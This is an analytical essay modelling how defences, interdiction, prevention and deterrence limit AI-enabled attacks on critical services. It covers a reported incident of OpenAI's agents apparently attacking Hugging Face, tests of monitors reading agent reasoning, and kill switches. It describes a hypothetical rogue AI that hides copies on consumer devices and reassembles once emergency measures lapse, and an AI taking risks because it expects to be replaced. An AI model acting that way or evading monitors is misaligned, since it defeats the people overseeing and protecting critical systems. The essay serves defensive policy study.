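A hypothetical medical claims processor needs ten weeks to recover from a successful attack. Analysts expect that in six months, if its defences stay the same, such attacks will come every five weeks. Before then, the company can cut recovery to six weeks by rehearsing a full restart, and harden its network so that 40 percent fewer attempts succeed. Its long-term plan is meant to cut recovery to two weeks and successful attempts by 90 percent, but will take four years.

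| Defences assumed | Recovery time | Strike interval | Tempo ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 |
| Achievable in six months | 6 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Long-term plan | 2 weeks | 50 weeks | 0.04 |

The achievable ratio is below 1, but this is a single service that fails completely when struck. If strikes arrive at random and each one restarts the recovery, the service will be down about half the time, so faster recovery and hardening are not enough by themselves. If the minimum is half the normal volume and the company can also arrange for competitors to handle 60 percent of the claims within a few days, the function would fall below its minimum only during the switch. That assumes the competitors don't use the same vulnerable software and that the attacker doesn't strike them too.

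Analysts need to repeat the calculation as defences and attackers change. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose rating how well countries could cope with AI risks, partly by how quickly they install patches, but acknowledge that such a rating describes only one moment. For the claims service, a new model that doubled the number of strikes would raise the achievable ratio from 0.7 to 1.4. If the service would still fall below its minimum after every achievable improvement, the company would need someone to stop the attacker.

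## When interdiction becomes necessary and whether it can keep up

When better defences are not enough, someone has to reduce the number of strikes, though they rarely have to stop all of them. How many they must stop depends on how far the tempo ratio exceeds what the function can tolerate. They also have to act quickly, and act again when the attacker returns.

### The share of strikes to stop

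The *tolerable ratio* is the highest tempo ratio at which a function stays above its minimum. If interdiction stops half of the strikes, the strike interval doubles and the actual ratio halves. In general, stopping a share *s* of the strikes multiplies the ratio by 1 − *s*. Interdiction has done enough when the result is no higher than the tolerable ratio, which gives:

required share = 1 − (tolerable ratio / actual ratio)

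The table applies this to a function with a tolerable ratio of 2.

| Actual ratio | Required share | Strikes that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | None | All |
| 2.5 | 20% | 4 in 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 40 | 95% | 1 in 20 |

Stopping 90 percent of strikes would be more than enough at a ratio of 10, but at a ratio of 40 it would still leave a ratio of 4, twice what the function can tolerate.

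The formula counts strikes, so blocking attempts that would have failed anyway doesn't help. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't respond to interdiction by trying more often. If the attacker doubles the number of attempts, a ratio of 4 becomes 8 and the required share rises from 50 to 75 percent. Compounding also raises the required share. In the version of the town where each unrepaired outage lengthens repairs by 10 percent, keeping the mean loss to 20 percent requires a basic ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2, so interdiction would have to stop 58 percent of weekly strikes.

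The ratio at which interdiction becomes necessary differs greatly between functions. The town that needs half its supply 99 percent of the time can tolerate a ratio of only 1.8, so at a ratio of 4, someone has to stop 55 percent of strikes. If each strike removed 2 percent of supply instead of 10, the town could tolerate a ratio of 15 and would need no interdiction at 4. A town that depends on one transformer can tolerate a ratio of only 0.1 if it accepts 10 percent downtime and the attacker can time each strike to the end of a repair. Even at a ratio of 0.5, interdiction there would have to stop 80 percent of strikes.

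Better defences reduce the share of strikes that interdiction has to stop. Suppose no competitor can take over the medical claims processor's work, and the processor must be working 90 percent of the time. If strikes are random and each one restarts the recovery, its tolerable ratio is about 0.1. Interdiction would then have to stop 95 percent of strikes with the company's current defences, 85 percent with the defences it can have in six months, and none once it completes its four-year plan. The company therefore needs outside help only until its own defences are ready.

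When harm is irreversible, interdiction must stop nearly every attack. If such a strike would otherwise succeed once a century on average, cutting the chance of one within 50 years from 39 percent to 1 percent requires stopping 98 percent of them. If the attacker could otherwise succeed once a year, reaching the same 1 percent would require stopping 99.98 percent.

### Interdiction's own clock

Before defenders can disable an attacker, they have to detect the attack, attribute it to someone or something, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The total is the *disruption time*, and strikes continue throughout it. The attacker then stays quiet for its reconstitution time, after which the cycle begins again. Over many cycles:

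share stopped = reconstitution time / (disruption time + reconstitution time)

In the town with weekly strikes and four-week repairs, suppose disrupting the attacker takes three weeks and the attacker then needs six weeks to return. In each nine-week cycle, the attacker strikes three times instead of nine, so interdiction stops two-thirds of the strikes. The average number of simultaneous outages falls from 4 to about 1.3, below a tolerable ratio of 2.

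But the three strikes come close together, so all three outages overlap for two weeks in every nine. During those two weeks, the town has only 70 percent of its supply. If it needs at least 80 percent, it fails in those weeks even though its supply averages 87 percent. The table shows how the average and the peak change with the two times.

| Disruption time | Reconstitution time | Strikes stopped | Average outages | Peak outages |
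|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interdiction | | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 86% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 67% | 1.3 | 3 |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 weeks | 1 week | 25% | 3 | 3 |

When disruption takes six weeks, it halves the average backlog but doesn't lower the peak, because the backlog reaches its full size before anyone stops the attacker. In this example, interdiction can't lower the peak if it takes longer than a repair.

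Combining the two formulas gives the longest disruption time that defenders can afford:

longest disruption time = reconstitution time × tolerable ratio / (actual ratio − tolerable ratio)

If the tolerable ratio is 2 and the actual ratio is 4, defenders can take as long to stop the attacker as the attacker takes to return. If the actual ratio is 40, they have one-nineteenth of that time, which is about two days for an attacker who returns in six weeks and about nine hours for one who returns in a week. AI could shorten the time defenders have both by raising the strike rate and by helping attackers rebuild.

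This calculation applies to interdiction that temporarily disables an attacker. Air defences such as Ukraine's stop missiles one by one, so the share of attacks they stop is simply their interception rate.

### How quickly disrupted attackers return

The best measurements of reconstitution time come from police action against criminal services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to flood a target with traffic and knock it offline. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest, about half of those operating. Twenty-three never returned, but half of the other 25 were back within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, half within 42 hours. Operators also rebuilt faster, with the median time from registering a new address to reopening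 falling from eight hours to two.

The difference between equipment and function also applies to attackers. The websites were the booters' equipment, but what mattered to victims was the number of attacks. That number fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. Part of the fall may not have been due to the police, because such attacks often dip around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect. Many individual services never recovered, and returning sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. But smaller new services replaced them, and the two largest booters survived both waves.

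These figures imply a small long-run effect. The two waves were 20 weeks apart. If each had cut attacks by 30 percent for six weeks, and police had kept launching a wave every 20 weeks, they would have stopped about 9 percent of attacks on average. That would be enough only for a function whose ratio was no more than about a tenth above the tolerable level.

Wider disruption seems to last longer. *Booting the booters*, an earlier study, found that attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks after the hacking forum HackForums closed its market for these services. The results also depend on what investigators seize. In May 2025 an international operation took down much of the infrastructure of Lumma Stealer, malware that steals information from infected computers. SC Media reports that Lumma was close to normal two months later because the authorities had failed to seize its central server. Later that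 year a campaign exposed Lumma's alleged core members. According to Trend Micro, a security company, Lumma's activity then declined markedly, but many customers moved to rival malware, and Lumma itself was growing again by late October.

The results for ransomware are somewhat better. Tom Meurs, a doctoral researcher who spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams, found that their interventions disrupted about half of the groups they targeted. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports that the survivors usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims. Interdiction can therefore reduce both the number of strikes and the damage from each. But a "disrupted" group may still be attacking. According to The Record, Britain's National Crime Agency uses the word when a group is "unable to operate at usual levels of activity".

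None of these cases involved an AI-run campaign. Booters need customers, who have to find the new website and trust it. An attacker that runs AI agents for its own purposes needs only computers, a copy of the model and a way into the target, so it might return sooner than a booter. But a capable model needs powerful hardware, which is harder to replace than a web address.

Even a brief disruption can help if defenders time it well. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper summary by the booter study's researchers, notes that short disruptions help most when attacks are heavy, such as during school holidays. Six quiet weeks would also give the claims processor time to complete one recovery with its improved defences.

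### Detecting, attributing and deciding

Finding out who is responsible for an attack can take longer than the attack itself. OpenAI says it found on July 20, 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) gave a similar problem to 50 players in four groups. Seventeen of the players were current or former US officials. Acting as the president's national security advisers, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but they did not know who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

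The designers wrote that week into the scenario, so it isn't a measurement of how long attribution takes. The exercise is more useful for showing how players would respond to each possible attacker. If China had launched the attack, players saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

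Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These steps shorten the disruption time because they can start before the attack is attributed. But players rated the government's ability to shut down compromised systems as poor. The government would depend on the companies that make and run those systems, some of them abroad.

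Deciding whether to interdict can cause further delay. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

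One remedy is to decide in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as those caused by AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings become unsafe. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each of which needs approval at a higher level. The strongest measures, needed against the most dangerous attackers, would therefore take the longest to approve unless leaders had agreed beforehand when to use them.

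### Off switches in late 2026

AI companies have begun building ways to stop their own agents, but no single switch turns off AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several partial measures. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the first steps of interdiction would have taken less than an hour instead of more than a week, but this is OpenAI's own claim about an attack it had already studied.

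A fast response helps only if the monitor detects the attack. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, according to Axios. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. If real attacks were equally hard to detect, a monitor like this could stop at most half of them. That would be just enough at a ratio of 4 but far too little at a ratio of 40. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary misuse may be easier to catch.

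These measures also reach only agents that the company runs. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, has the same limit. It lets a business halt its own agents and block the credentials they use, but a criminal running an open-weight model on private machines would not install it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid license. The license requirement could reach private machines, but countries would have to agree to build it into all cutting-edge chips, and chips already sold would lack it.

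### A rogue AI that has already spread

The hardest case for interdiction is an AI system that nobody controls and that has copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice:

- The military could detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.
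- The government could try to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central address directory have their headquarters in the United States, which makes the directory the easiest target. But other computers keep copies of its records, and an AI could connect to numerical addresses without it. Physically disconnecting the whole network would mean cutting too many cables and exchange points to be feasible.
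- Programmers could release other AI tools to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to hunt it down. Defenders could give a hunter entire data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge. But a hunter kept under tight control might be too weak to win, and one given more freedom might itself escape control.

Vermeer finds the AI tools more promising but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate removing the AI without the internet. His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, so it doesn't show that all interdiction would fail. He thinks local measures would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets.

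Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Only the first kind calls for a response plan, because in the second the disruption time is effectively infinite and no plan made during the crisis can shorten it. Engineers may be able to turn an "impossible" case into an "extremely costly" one beforehand, for example by building robots that stop working without regular authorization from people, or by fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override. The framework doesn't cover detection and verification, so it doesn't establish whether authorities would know in time that they needed to act.

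Reconstitution may also be unusually fast. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI. In this hypothetical case, the reconstitution time would depend on how long governments kept the measures in place.

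### The harm that interdiction does

Interdiction can itself take away the function it is meant to protect. Suppose the town has to cut off all power for two days in every nine-week cycle to disrupt the attacker. This adds at most 3 percentage points to a mean loss of 13 percent, which is still far better than the 40 percent lost without interdiction. But if the town needs at least half its supply 99 percent of the time, the shutdown alone breaks that standard, because it leaves the town without power about 3 percent of the time. Without interdiction, strikes exactly a week apart would never push supply below 60 percent, so by this standard the town would do better to leave the attacker alone.

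Gruetzemacher proposes a similar comparison for whole societies, in which authorities would use a containment measure only when the incident's damage is about as great as the damage the measure would cause. At the extreme, shutting down power and production could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He therefore recommends preparing for the shutdowns as well as for the attack. Stored food and backup power would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one in time.

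A wrong attribution delays the disruption of the real attacker. If one attribution in three is wrong and each mistake adds another three weeks, the average disruption time in the town rises from 3 weeks to 4.5, and the share of strikes stopped falls from 67 to 57 percent. A wrong attribution also harms whoever is blamed, and they may retaliate, so a government that wrongly attacked another country's networks could end up facing two attackers.

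### When resilience and interdiction both fail

An analyst can now apply two tests to the same function. Resilience is enough if the best achievable defences keep the function above its minimum. Interdiction works if it stops enough of the remaining strikes, quickly enough to limit the peaks as well as the average, without itself pushing the function below its minimum.

| | Interdiction passes | Interdiction fails |
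|---|---|---|
| Resilience passes | Interdiction is optional and worth doing if its benefits exceed its harm | Rely on resilience and repeat the test as attackers improve |
| Resilience fails | Interdiction is necessary, alongside the improved defences | Prevent attackers from gaining the ability, or deter them from using it |

The bottom-right case shows that the fifth premise of the argument for interdiction needs correcting, because interdiction is not the last way to lower the strike rate. Prevention and deterrence also lower it, and they may work where interdiction would be too slow. Vermeer similarly concludes from his three measures that if nothing would reliably stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, people must avoid ever facing one.

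Prevention means keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers, or keeping AI systems from becoming attackers. Companies can protect their most capable models from theft and have them refuse harmful requests, governments can track advanced chips, and researchers can make AI systems less likely to act against human wishes. All of this has to happen early, because controls on a new ability may work for only a few months before open-weight models catch up. A government that waits until its own attack records show a high tempo ratio has probably missed its chance to prevent those attacks. To act in time, it would need to run the test on forecasts.

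Deterrence discourages attackers who already have the ability. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Booter customers are much easier to deter than a government or an organised criminal group would be. Many are young, and visitors used no public proxy or VPN to hide in about 98 percent of visits to the seized websites.

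The idea that anyone could deter an AI system is speculative. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI considering a takeover would see more ways to fail if society could withstand its attacks and was clearly willing to shut down the systems it depended on. This assumes the AI plans ahead and has something to lose. He also points out that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take significant risks, since it would gain nothing by waiting.

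Deterrence can work with slower attribution than interdiction can, because a state can punish an attacker months after the attack. But if potential attackers don't believe that someone will eventually identify them, deterrence fails and only prevention is left.
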